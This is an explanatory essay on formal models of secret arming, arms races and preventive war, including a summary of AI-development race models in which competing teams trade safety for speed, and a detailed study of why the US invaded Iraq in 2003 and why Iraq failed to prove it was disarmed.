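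Jackson and Morelli prove that the mixture must contain at least three kinds of force. "Doves" arm lightly and never attack, though they are sometimes attacked. "Hawks" arm heavily, sometimes attack, and are never attacked themselves. "Deterrents" fall in between, with enough arms to put off a hawk, so wars happen when hawks meet doves.

In an earlier model by Powell, countries took turns adjusting their forces and reached a permanent stalemate without war. Jackson and Morelli trace the difference between that result and theirs to timing. If a country can still change some part of its forces while its rival is responding, neither can settle on a level that keeps the peace. Seeing the finished forces does not solve this problem, because one side may already have armed too little by then.

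Jackson and Morelli then allow some chance that the countries can sign a binding settlement after seeing each other's forces. A higher chance of settlement makes peace more likely overall. But it also spreads the countries' choices of arms further apart, so hawks meet doves more often, and war is more likely when no settlement is available. The countries build some of the extra arms only to win better terms, so both can end up worse off. Jackson and Morelli find matching trends in data on disputes and armaments from 1816 to 2000, but so much else changed over those years that the data only weakly support the model.

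### Watching a programme whose progress is uncertain

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models a deterrer that knows its target has a weapons programme but not how close the programme is to success. The deterrer already has the new weapon, and in each period the target has some chance of getting it. The model takes the programme as given, so the target never decides whether to start it or give it up.

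Let λ be the chance that the target succeeds in the coming period, Δ the resulting fall in the deterrer's odds of winning a war, and *c* the cost of a war to both sides together in each later period. *W* is what the deterrer would get per period from a war now, and δ is the weight it puts on the next period. It attacks if

λ(Δ − *c*)δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − *W*.

The left side is the future loss the deterrer expects to avoid by attacking now. The right side is what it gives up by attacking, because a target that wants to avoid war would let it have the whole pie for now. Suppose the deterrer's chance of winning would fall from 90 to 50 per cent, a war costs each side 0.1 per period, and δ is 0.9. Then the deterrer attacks only if the target's chance of success in the coming period is above about 11 per cent.

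Early in a programme, the chance that the target will succeed in any given year is usually lower, so the deterrer puts off war and watches. If it can see everything, it attacks when the target reaches the last step, because the chance of success is then close to 100 per cent. If it can see nothing, it can't tell which of many years will bring success. A steady 5 per cent chance each year would never provoke an attack, and the target would get its weapon in peace. In this model, the target hides its progress because secrecy reduces the risk of war.

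Bas and Coe apply this to the Soviet bomb of 1949. American leaders knew about the Soviet programme but expected it to take much longer, which may partly explain why they did not attack. A target cannot get the same protection just by claiming to be far from success, because every target would make that claim and the deterrer would ignore it. But a target that really is making slow progress can gain by letting inspectors confirm it.

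The result depends heavily on the assumption that the programme goes ahead regardless. In Debs and Monteiro's model, full visibility keeps the target from starting a programme. Visibility is therefore most dangerous when a programme already exists and its owner will not give it up.

In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, the target chooses whether to invest in a programme that has two steps to complete. In each period the deterrer either gets an accurate report of how far the programme has progressed or gets no report. Without an agreement to stop, the target always invests. If the deterrer would attack on learning that the target had completed the first step, it also has to decide how long to go without a report before attacking.

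If the target clears the first hurdle with probability ε in each period and the second with probability λ, then after *i* periods without news the deterrer should believe that the target has cleared the first with probability

*S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* = ε(α + α² + … + αⁱ) and α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε).

If the target has a 30 per cent chance of clearing the first hurdle in each period and a 10 per cent chance of clearing the second, the deterrer's suspicion is 28 per cent after one period of silence, 60 per cent after three and 94 per cent after ten. If the chances are reversed, its suspicion never rises above 26 per cent, because a target that had cleared the harder first hurdle would probably have finished soon afterwards. The deterrer can therefore attack one kind of programme but not the other after the same length of silence.

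Bas and Coe describe some of the resulting wars as "mistaken". In their model, the target always invests when there is no agreement, so the deterrer misjudges how advanced the programme is. Iraq in 2003 was different, because the deterrer was wrong about whether there was a programme at all.

They also find that better monitoring can encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. For example, a deterrer with poor information may attack on suspicion, while one with better information may wait for a clear report. Waiting avoids some unnecessary wars but lets some programmes succeed. Suppose that in each period the deterrer has a 50 per cent chance of learning the programme's stage, and the target again has a 10 per cent chance of clearing the second hurdle. Once the target has cleared the first hurdle, it has about an 18 per cent chance of getting the bomb before the report arrives.

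### Races in which the danger is an accident

The danger in all these models is war, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) it is a disaster caused by AI. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. They cannot attack each other, but each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI causes a disaster, which would harm everyone.

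Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the best performance wins, and the probability that its AI causes no disaster equals its safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At zero, the team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at one, it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

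When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is as safe as its lead allows. If enmity is one, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster 90 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the model to study companies, calls this a race to the bottom on safety, because each firm that cuts its precautions gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

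*Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising its finding that more information increases the danger. The table shows this for two teams with an enmity of one.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if capabilities run from 0 to 2 | Chance of disaster if they run from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

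A team that knows neither team's capability has little reason to give up safety for a small gain in speed, since it may already be far ahead or far behind. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety most when it is weak, so the worst accidents happen when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the worst accidents happen when the teams are close. Doubling the range of capabilities cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter but only halves the chance that they are close, so the gap between the last two rows widens.

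### When information makes a race safer

The team with the best performance always wins in that model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, consider this too strong, since research involves luck. In their version, two states race for a dangerous technology, and a state with performance *a* beats one with performance *b* with probability

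e^(*ma*) / (e^(*ma*) + e^(*mb*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99 per cent chance if *m* is 50.

Learning about a rival can then make the race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. The second effect dominates only when small leads are very decisive. In the simulations, public information is more dangerous than each state knowing only about itself when *m* is above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below that, public information is safer. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting safety, and close rivals who can see each other restore their precautions fastest.

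Their historical example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When American leaders learned the truth in 1961, the US had 40 and the Soviets had 4. This is good evidence that secrecy can speed up a race, but weaker evidence about safety, since building too many missiles is different from building them carelessly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers more direct support, since participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

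### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state's progress might provoke an attack, but in their model the racers cannot strike each other. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the deterrer can attack but cannot speed up a programme of its own. Information about a rival's programme therefore has different effects in the two models. A deterrer that can rule out a secret programme has no reason to attack, but a racer that finds its rival close behind has a reason to skip safety tests.

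If a government could both attack its rival and race against it, greater transparency could make it less likely to bomb a rival that has no programme, but more likely to cause an accident in its own laboratories. Much would depend on what the transparency revealed. To avoid a mistaken preventive war, the government needs to know whether its rival has a programme. In the race models and in Bas and Coe's 2012 model, the harm comes from knowing how capable the rival is or how far it has got.

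| Model | Who arms | What is hidden | What transparency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debs and Monteiro | The target | Whether it is arming | Prevents arming and war if detection is good enough |
| Meirowitz and Sartori | Both sides | How much each has armed | Would end the guessing that leads to war, but each side prefers to hide |
| Meirowitz and colleagues | The target | Whether it has armed | Prevents war but not arming |
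| Jackson and Morelli | Both sides | Only the rival's choice while each is making its own | Does not prevent war, because the forces become visible too late |
| Bas and Coe, 2012 | The target | How far the programme has got | Makes an attack more likely as success approaches |
| Bas and Coe, 2016 | The target | Investment and progress | Lets the deterrer wait, which can help the target to finish |
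| Armstrong and colleagues | All the teams | Capabilities | Raises the risk of an accident |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Both states | Capabilities | Raises the risk of an accident if small leads are decisive, and otherwise tends to lower it |

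## Iraq in 2003: what Washington could see and why it attacked

Debs and Monteiro built their model with the 2003 invasion of Iraq in mind. The war seems to fit the model closely, since a very strong state attacked a weak one on suspicion of secret arming, without conclusive evidence, and then found no programme. But the model explains the war only if US officials really were uncertain about Iraq's weapons and that uncertainty drove their decision, and scholars still disagree about both points.

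### What the agencies and the inspectors reported

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the ceasefire terms barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, known together as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). UN inspectors then destroyed most, if not all, of the equipment Iraq could have used to build a nuclear bomb (Butt, 2019, *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*). The inspectors left in December 1998, just before US and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. During that time, the outside world had to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and defectors.

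Early in 2002, US intelligence agencies did not count Iraq among their five most pressing concerns. They agreed with their British counterparts that sanctions and air patrols had contained the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, though they were not certain that he had disarmed. According to a British assessment from February 2002, Iraq would need at least five years to build a nuclear device even if it escaped sanctions, and two more years to build a warhead.

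The main American document is the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement by all the intelligence agencies. Members of Congress, not the White House, demanded it after Vice President Dick Cheney made emphatic claims about Iraq's nuclear progress, and the agencies wrote it in a few weeks. They expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its forbidden programmes. Most of them thought that it had restarted nuclear work after the inspectors left, and they had moderate confidence that it would have a bomb between 2007 and 2009.

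The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, finding no compelling case that Iraq was making a serious effort to get nuclear weapons. The agencies also disagreed about 60,000 aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Energy and State Departments thought they were for ordinary rockets, although the Energy Department accepted on other grounds that nuclear work had resumed.

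Inspectors returned in November 2002 and made more than 700 visits to over 500 sites by the following March. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the UN Security Council in January that Iraq was giving inspectors prompt access to sites but had still not accounted for large stocks it once held. In February he warned the Council not to conclude that the missing items existed, but also not to rule it out. In March he reported better cooperation and asked for several more months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled nuclear inspections, had found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began on 20 March.

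### Why a search could not prove a negative

The more likely a search is to find a secret weapons programme, the stronger the evidence against one when the search finds nothing. Suppose an official initially sees a 50 per cent chance that a programme exists. A fruitless search should lower that estimate to 9 per cent if inspectors would find a real programme 90 per cent of the time, but only to 41 per cent if they would find it 30 per cent of the time.

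In their October 2002 estimate, US agencies wrote that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's weapons efforts because Iraq was so good at concealment. They had reason to think so, because after the 1991 war inspectors had uncovered a nuclear programme far more advanced than the agencies had suspected, and Iraq then obstructed inspections for years. But an official who attributes every empty building to skilful hiding is assuming that inspectors have almost no chance of finding hidden weapons, so no number of visits will change that official's mind.

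A search that found nothing would also have covered only what Iraq was doing at the time. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, stress that US officials could not be sure of detecting a later attempt to arm in time either. The obvious remedy was to keep the inspectors in Iraq. A former senior US intelligence official told Butt that inspections like those later used in Iran could have dealt with the uncertainty without a war.

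Another difficulty for the hidden-arming explanation is that, by March 2003, the evidence was least ambiguous about nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro rest their case on these weapons because only they would have shifted the balance of power enough. Most of what Blix could not account for was chemical and biological. A search that finds nothing is much stronger evidence against a nuclear programme, which needs large plants and unusual imports, than against a few litres of anthrax, which fit in a refrigerator.

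### Why 2003, and why not North Korea

Debs and Monteiro attribute the timing of the war to two effects of the attacks of 11 September 2001. US leaders lost faith in their agencies' ability to spot a threat in time, which in the model means a lower probability of detection. They also grew more afraid of the consequences of an Iraqi bomb, especially that Iraq might pass one to terrorists. In the model, this means a greater loss from letting the target arm. Both changes make war more likely.

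Debs and Monteiro's reading gives a fairly exact meaning to the "one percent doctrine", a rule attributed to Cheney that the United States should treat a very unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. They think that US leaders expected a war to do orders of magnitude less harm than living with, or later removing, a nuclear-armed Saddam. In the two-period model, if the loss from an armed rival is a hundred times the loss from war, a one per cent chance that the rival is arming is enough to justify an attack. At that threshold, where the deterrer is indifferent between attacking and waiting, 99 of every 100 attacks prompted by an ambiguous signal would hit a target that was not arming.

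The lower probability of detection is harder to accept as a cause of the invasion. The United States knew least about Iraq between December 1998 and September 2001, when there were no inspectors in the country. It was just as dominant then, but it did not invade. When it invaded in 2003, hundreds of inspections had just given it a clearer view of Iraq. Debs and Monteiro could answer that Iraq admitted the inspectors only because an army was gathering on its border, and that access might have ended once the army went home. That is a fair point, but it leaves the greater fear of the consequences to explain most of the decision to invade.

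It is not obvious why al-Qaeda's attacks should have made officials more afraid of Iraq. In *Article Review Forum 110* (Rovner 2019), the political scientist Richard Hanania accepts that officials had reason to worry more about terrorism but sees no reason for them to worry more about Iraq in particular. Saddam apparently expected the attacks to make Washington see him as a possible ally against Islamic extremists. Debs and Monteiro concede that rational choice theory takes preferences as given and cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much.

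Debs and Monteiro respond to the common objection that a government worried about nuclear weapons should have attacked North Korea first, since North Korea, unlike Iraq, did have a nuclear weapons programme. They argue that North Korea could have inflicted terrible damage on South Korea with conventional weapons alone, so a war there would have been far more destructive than one against Iraq. They add that the United States already had so few military options against North Korea that a North Korean bomb would not have reduced them much.

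The first part of the reply is convincing. The second fits poorly with their account of Iraq, because the fear of a bomb in terrorist hands doesn't depend on how easily the United States could invade the country that built it, and should have applied to North Korea at least as strongly. The cost of war alone is enough to explain the choice. The comparison doesn't help much to identify the motive, though, since a government looking for an easy victory would also have picked Iraq.

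Anyone applying the theory risks fitting the cost estimates to the outcome. Debs and Monteiro opposed a strike on Iran's nuclear sites because it would cost too much and would probably not stop the programme. A commentator in the Washington Monthly asked how bombing a few facilities could be too costly when invading and occupying a country for most of a decade was not. Part of the answer is that an invasion could remove the regime and a few air raids could not, so the invasion's effect would have lasted longer. But the theory needs a measure of expected costs taken from before the decision, because otherwise almost any choice of target will fit it.

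### Conviction instead of doubt

David Lake is the critic closest to Debs and Monteiro. He agrees with them about the effects of 11 September and about North Korea, and accepts that Iraq's inability to make binding commitments was central. But in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he concludes that private information was not an important obstacle to a deal. He argues that leaders in both capitals deceived themselves, and that explaining this requires a new behavioural theory of war based on how people actually form beliefs.

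Lake objects on Duck of Minerva that US officials felt no doubt about Iraq's weapons. In the model, a deterrer that starts a war by mistake always knows it may be wrong, so if Lake is right, the invasion was a different kind of error from the one the model describes.

Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain that Saddam was arming but could not rule it out. The October estimate's high confidence that Iraq's programmes were continuing supports Lake, while its moderate confidence about the date of a bomb, and the State Department's dissent, support Debs and Monteiro. But what the agencies wrote is an imperfect guide to what Cheney or President George W. Bush believed. Their public statements expressed little doubt, but those statements were meant to persuade.

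Lake's other main complaint is that the administration judged the effectiveness of a war only by whether it would remove Saddam, and gave little thought to the anarchy that might follow or to the cost of governing Iraq. Lake suspects that some of this neglect was deliberate, because an honest forecast would have lost public support.

Debs and Monteiro accept that the administration was biased and that it demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof that Iraq had no weapons. They argue that these errors were not necessary for the war and so were not really among its causes. That conclusion seems hasty, because their explanation depends on the expected cost of war being low. If officials expected a low cost because they refused to look at the likely aftermath, that refusal is part of the explanation. The model can predict an attack from the mistaken estimate, but the estimate itself still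 has to be explained. On this point, their account and the one based on bias are more compatible than either side allows.

### Whether politics shaped the intelligence

Lake, Debs and Monteiro all treat the administration's fear of Iraqi weapons as sincere. Others think the administration distorted the intelligence to support a decision it had already made.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), blamed the error mainly on the intelligence agencies. He argued that no responsible analyst with the information available to Western governments could have concluded that the programmes had ended, and that there is little reason to doubt that Bush and his colleagues believed what they said. In support of this position, Stieb notes in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) that few analysts anywhere, including in countries that opposed the war, realised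 that Iraq was producing essentially nothing.

Joshua Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts* argues the opposite. In his account, pressure from policymakers changed the content and tone of key estimates, and the claim that the agencies misled the administration comes only from the government itself. Butt adds evidence about how officials used intelligence. In January 2003 Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The claim rested on forged documents. German intelligence officers warned that a defector codenamed "Curveball", the source of the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, was unreliable. In July 2002 Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, returned from Washington and told Prime Minister Tony Blair that the intelligence was being fixed around the policy.

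Jervis's side can point out that the administration also wanted evidence that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. A Pentagon memo of January 2002 reported few direct links, and a senior intelligence official told Butt that the agencies had pushed back strongly on the subject. If political pressure could produce any estimate, it should have produced one confirming that Iraq and al-Qaeda were working together, so the agencies' judgement on weapons probably had some independent basis, most likely Iraq's record of concealment. But agencies may also resist exaggeration less when they already believe the underlying claim, and Butt's sources suggest that they did resist less on weapons. The case for politicisation is strongest on the nuclear claims, where Butt reports that French, German and Russian intelligence were very sceptical.

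In the hidden-arming model, the ambiguity comes from the target's secrecy and the limits of the deterrer's spies. But if officials discarded the reassuring reports and kept the alarming ones, they produced much of the ambiguity themselves, and better satellites or more inspectors would not have prevented the war.

### A war to demonstrate power

Butt goes further and doubts that weapons were the motive at all. He calls the invasion a "performative war". He argues that the attacks of 11 September had humiliated the United States, and its leaders wanted to restore the belief that nobody could safely defy it. In his account, Afghanistan was too weak an opponent to make the point, so they chose Saddam, who had defied the United States for a decade and whom most Americans detested.

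On this view, no disclosure or concession by Iraq could have prevented the war. If winning a war gives the attacker a benefit that it could not get by agreement, and that benefit is worth more than what the war destroys, then no division of what is in dispute will satisfy both sides.

Butt's best evidence is from the first months after the attacks. On the evening of the attacks, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said privately that the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to show that it was big and strong. On 30 September he proposed to Bush that the war's aims should include new regimes in Afghanistan and in one or two other states that supported terrorism. Two months after the attacks, Bush asked for a new Iraq war plan. A paper from the military command for the Middle East, dated 27 November 2001, listed three ways a war with Iraq might start. One was a dispute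 over weapons inspections, a year before any inspector returned.

Butt also describes Washington's refusal to accept Iraqi cooperation. US officials gave the inspectors little help beyond a list of about three dozen suspected sites, none of which held weapons. Between December 2002 and March 2003 Iraqi intermediaries offered to let several thousand US troops or FBI agents search the country, but Washington declined. In August 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell had warned Bush that the UN might solve the problem, in which case there would be no war. A government whose main fear was hidden weapons should have welcomed an easy way to look for them.

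Replies to Butt's argument mostly concern its evidence. Hanania finds the argument plausible but sees no "smoking gun" in it. The November 2001 paper is a list of bullet points, and some of Butt's clearest quotations come from people outside the administration, such as Henry Kissinger. Lake had earlier dismissed the idea that the war was meant as a demonstration, because he doubted that the administration valued fighting for its own sake at more than the $50 billion it expected the war to cost. Butt reasonably answers that Lake gives no evidence for this, but he admits that a preventive motive is hard to rule out.

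The two motives may also be less distinct than Butt makes them. He quotes a biographer of Cheney who thought the war was meant to prevent a danger that might later emerge from Baghdad or any other government that was watching. This is still preventive reasoning, but it has more than one target. The models of secret arming leave this motive out because they include only one target and no other governments watching.

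Other scholars who stress American dominance think the aim was to spread democracy. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, later doubted that WMD were the main cause and pointed to ideology and the hope of democratic change. Butt replies that the available pre-war documents contain little about democracy and that the administration began to emphasize it seriously only in spring 2003. Stieb, however, cites a February 2003 speech in which Bush argued that the spread of democratic values was in the world's interest.

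### When Bush decided

Debs and Monteiro's argument depends heavily on when Bush decided to attack. Melvyn Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), a history that draws on interviews with insiders as well as documents, dates the decision to January 2003. According to Stieb's summary, Leffler thinks Bush was undecided through most of 2002 and used the threat of force to find out whether Iraq would disarm without a war, accepting that Saddam might stay in power for the time being. If Leffler is right, Bush was still seeking information in the autumn and attacked when it failed to reassure him, which is close to what Debs and Monteiro's argument requires.

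Michael Mazarr's *Leap of Faith* (2019) argues that the administration became irrevocably committed to Saddam's downfall in the last months of 2001, well before it made any formal decision. Stieb largely agrees, because the administration had already declared containment a failure, doubted that inspections could work, and set a standard for success that they were almost certain to fail. Stieb also warns that Leffler's witnesses have an obvious interest in saying they were open to peace.

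More documents may not settle this. Blair wrote to Bush on 11 October 2001 that he had no doubt they needed to deal with Saddam, and that they could devise a strategy for a later date. Butt takes this to mean that the two had already agreed on war, while Leffler reads Blair's letters from the period as setting a rough timetable for pressure on Iraq to disarm.

Stieb suggests that each school could explain part of the decision, with the pursuit of dominance explaining why Iraq was the target and the fear of another terrorist attack explaining the timing. This has some appeal, since American ambitions hardly changed between 1998 and 2003 and almost nobody thinks the invasion would have happened without 11 September. But it does not settle whether Iraq could have avoided the war by proving that it was unarmed, a question on which Leffler and Butt contradict each other.

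### Whether Al Gore would have gone to war

In *Explaining the Iraq War* (2012), Frank Harvey weighs the explanations by considering what Al Gore would have done had he not narrowly lost the 2000 election. He argues that Gore would probably have ended up invading too. Gore had a hawkish record on Iraq and would have faced the same intelligence, frightened public and evasive Saddam. Harvey thinks the neoconservatives, the officials and writers who pressed hardest for regime change, were irrelevant and lost most of the arguments over Iraq before the invasion.

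Hanania points to the October 2002 vote to authorise the use of force. About 97 per cent of Republicans in Congress supported it but only 43 per cent of Democrats, even after a long campaign for war by a very popular president. Another president might also have expected the war to cost more from the start, if he thought that years of rebuilding would have to follow an invasion.

The vote is decent evidence that the war depended on who was in office, though opposition legislators don't have to take the blame for the next attack. If Harvey were right, that would count against explanations based on the beliefs of a few officials. It would not favour hidden arming over a demonstration of power as the explanation for the war, because Butt also expects a President Gore would have felt pressure to fight.

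### What evidence would separate the explanations

The most telling evidence would be private, from the winter of 2002–03, and would show how leaders reacted as the inspectors kept finding nothing.

| Explanation | What leaders privately believed | How they would take an empty-handed search | What could have prevented the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden arming (Debs and Monteiro) | Iraq might be arming | With some relief, depending on how good the search was | Convincing and lasting inspections |
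| Self-delusion (Lake) | Iraq was certainly arming | As proof of deception | Advisers who challenged the belief and the expected cost |
| Demonstration of power (Butt) | Iraq's weapons were a useful argument | As a nuisance | Nothing that Iraq could offer |

A memo listing the inspection results that would be enough to call off the invasion, with Saddam still in power, would strongly support the first explanation. An order to reject any such result would support the third. The public record is some evidence against the simplest version of the hidden-arming account, because the administration became more hurried as the nuclear evidence against Iraq shrank. It does not refute the account, however. A government that thinks inspectors are easy to fool learns little from their reports, and a large invasion force cannot wait in the Gulf indefinitely.

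### What a single case can test

Debs and Monteiro say that their theory shows why war became more likely after 2001, and more likely against Iraq than against stronger states. They do not claim that it predicts the invasion, and say that theories rarely predict particular events. That caution is right, but it also means that the Iraq case could hardly have counted against the theory. In the earlier example with a detection probability of 0.5, 45 of 100 confrontations end in a mistaken war, 35 in a war against a real programme and 20 in peace, so the model would have been equally consistent with Bush staying out or with troops finding a bomb factory.

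A single outcome is also weak evidence for choosing between theories that both allow it. If the chance of a mistaken war with Iraq were 90 per cent under a rival theory and 45 per cent under the model, the invasion would double the odds in favour of the rival, which is about as much as a reader should learn from one event. And since Debs and Monteiro designed the model with Iraq in view, its good fit with Iraq's main features is unsurprising.

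Iraq is also famous because the attack happened and turned out to be a mistake. A model of probabilities needs other outcomes too, such as suspected programmes that nobody attacked and periods when the same two governments were just as suspicious of each other but did nothing.

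## Iraq in 2003: why an unarmed target did not prove its innocence

In Debs and Monteiro's model, an unarmed target cannot show that it is unarmed. Real governments can open their factories, hand over records and let their scientists talk. If doing so had no drawbacks and proved that a target was unarmed, every unarmed target would do it, and a refusal would be good evidence of guilt. Iraq had almost nothing left to hide and no hope of defeating an invasion, yet it let inspectors back in late and told them less than it knew.

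### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the US government sent a team of specialists, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. According to the CIA, its senior civilian advisers, David Kay and later Charles Duelfer, had both worked on the UN inspections of the 1990s. The group set out its conclusions in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and companion chapters on each type of weapon.

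| Type of weapon | What Iraq had done | What remained in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ended the programme in 1991 | Scientists with fading skills, and some hidden documents |
| Chemical | Secretly destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991 | A few old shells, and enough industry to make mustard gas in quantity within three to six months |
| Biological | Secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and gave up the programme around the end of 1995 | Know-how, and seed cultures that one official had kept |
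| Long-range missiles | Apparently kept no Scud-type missiles after 1991 | Missiles that went somewhat beyond the permitted 150 km, and designs for ranges of up to 1,000 km |

Even the Survey Group could not complete the accounts. Iraq had declared 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents. The investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed all the warheads and at least 132 of the bombs, but fragments of up to 25 more bombs may remain undiscovered. They also found no clear record of how Iraq had disposed of its bulk agent. An occupying power with many of the officials in custody could not close these gaps, so Iraq could hardly have closed them for the inspectors in a few weeks. Iraq could have stopped lying about them, but it knowingly gave the UN false information right up to the war.

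The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions first and then rebuild his weapons, concentrating on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. He also wanted a nuclear capability eventually. His government stopped nuclear scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and raised their pay. But the Survey Group found no written plan for rearming and no team of planners. It inferred Saddam's intention largely from what his lieutenants understood him to want, and many of them were prisoners who feared prosecution.

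A target in the model is either arming or not arming. Iraq was not arming but hoped to later, so even complete disclosure would have proved only that it had no programme at the time.

### How Iraq destroyed its own evidence

The 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to give up its banned weapons under UN supervision. The Security Council could then lift the sanctions that were ruining Iraq's economy. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), a seminar based on the papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors, senior weapons scientists advised full disclosure because they saw no way to hide sites with thousands of employees. But Hussein Kamil, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, decided that Iraq would declare only what it thought outsiders already knew.

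The plan failed almost at once. Inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment that only a nuclear weapons programme could use, but Iraq kept denying for several more days that it had one. Iraq also still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors did not know about. That summer, Iraqi units secretly burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground. Several officials later explained independently that they had feared an attack if they admitted to more weapons.

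Iraq also destroyed most of the records that could have confirmed this, according to a CIA review quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. So Iraq had carried out much of the disarmament the UN demanded, but nobody could check it afterwards.

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, and much less because it feared exposure of its past. This was sensible at the time. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, also thought at first that the cover-up was meant to save the programme, but by 1993 he saw it as mostly a reaction to foreign pressure. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the agencies never seriously revisited their judgement as Iraq's behaviour changed.

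### Why confession did not pay

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how the UN became less likely to lift sanctions whether Iraqi leaders made further admissions or continued their denials.

In 1995, when inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme, Saddam's ministers argued over whether to admit to it. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to. Kamil objected that Iraq had written its chemical declarations to conceal the biological work, and that one confession would reopen every file. In July they compromised. Iraq admitted making large amounts of biological agent but denied putting any of it into weapons, which was hard to believe.

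In August Kamil fled to Jordan after a family quarrel and began talking to the inspectors. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they packed hidden documents from all the programmes, locked them in a henhouse on his farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later called this a genuine attempt to tell the truth while saving face. At the time it made matters worse, because the documents showed how much Iraq had hidden for four years.

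An honest confession can raise suspicion even if everyone reasons well. If a state admits that it hid a programme from inspectors for years, the deterrer has reason to think that its inspectors miss more than it had assumed, so their failure to find a programme now is weaker evidence that none exists. This cannot happen in Debs and Monteiro's model, where both sides know the detection probability from the start.

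### The belief that sanctions would stay

Confession might still have been worthwhile if it had brought relief from sanctions. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given the Americans everything and had not received "even a piece of bread." Iraq kept trying for some years, and in 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring in the hope that sanctions would end. But by the winter of 1995–96 Saddam and his advisers had largely concluded that no amount of compliance would end them. He told his advisers more than once that Iraq would be under sanctions with or without inspectors.

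American officials then confirmed Saddam's suspicion. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it US policy to overthrow his government.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* calls this problem the assurance dilemma. A threat can change a target's behaviour only if the target expects to escape punishment by complying. If it expects the same punishment either way, even a small drawback to disclosure is enough to deter it.

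Kamil's defection helps test these explanations. Once he had fled, Iraq had much less to lose by disclosing what he knew, and it disclosed a great deal. This fits a fear of confessing better than a wish to keep enemies guessing. The recordings are also good evidence, because Saddam was not speaking to a foreign audience. In 1998 he told his colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw." But he may have been performing for them, and some of his senior officials did not believe him.

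### How inspections can help an attacker

Iraq also worried about what else the inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a target that can choose to open itself to monitoring. Monitoring makes secret arming easier to detect, and the deterring state can offer the target a better share of what they are bargaining over for as long as it sees no sign of arming. But monitoring may also make an attack on the target more effective.

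Suppose the two sides share a pie worth 1 in each period and value each period at 90 per cent of the one before, so all the pies together are worth 10 today. While the target is closed, a war would give the deterrer 6 and the target 2, and destroy the other 2. A target that had armed would get 7. Each period, the target can spend 0.1 on an attempt to arm, which has a 30 per cent chance of success. Without a deal, the deterrer would attack at once. A deal would save the 2 that war would destroy, leaving it for them to share, but it must meet two conditions.

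1. **The target must not want to cheat.** Secret arming would bring it 0.9 × 0.3 × (7 − 2) − 0.1 = 1.25 more than a war. But the target would lose its reward for complying, worth at most 2, if the attempt succeeded and became visible, or if it failed and the deterrer detected it. If τ is the probability of detection, the target complies only if 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 2 is at least 1.25, so τ has to be at least 0.56. If satellites and spies would detect only 30 per cent of attempts, the target has to admit inspectors.
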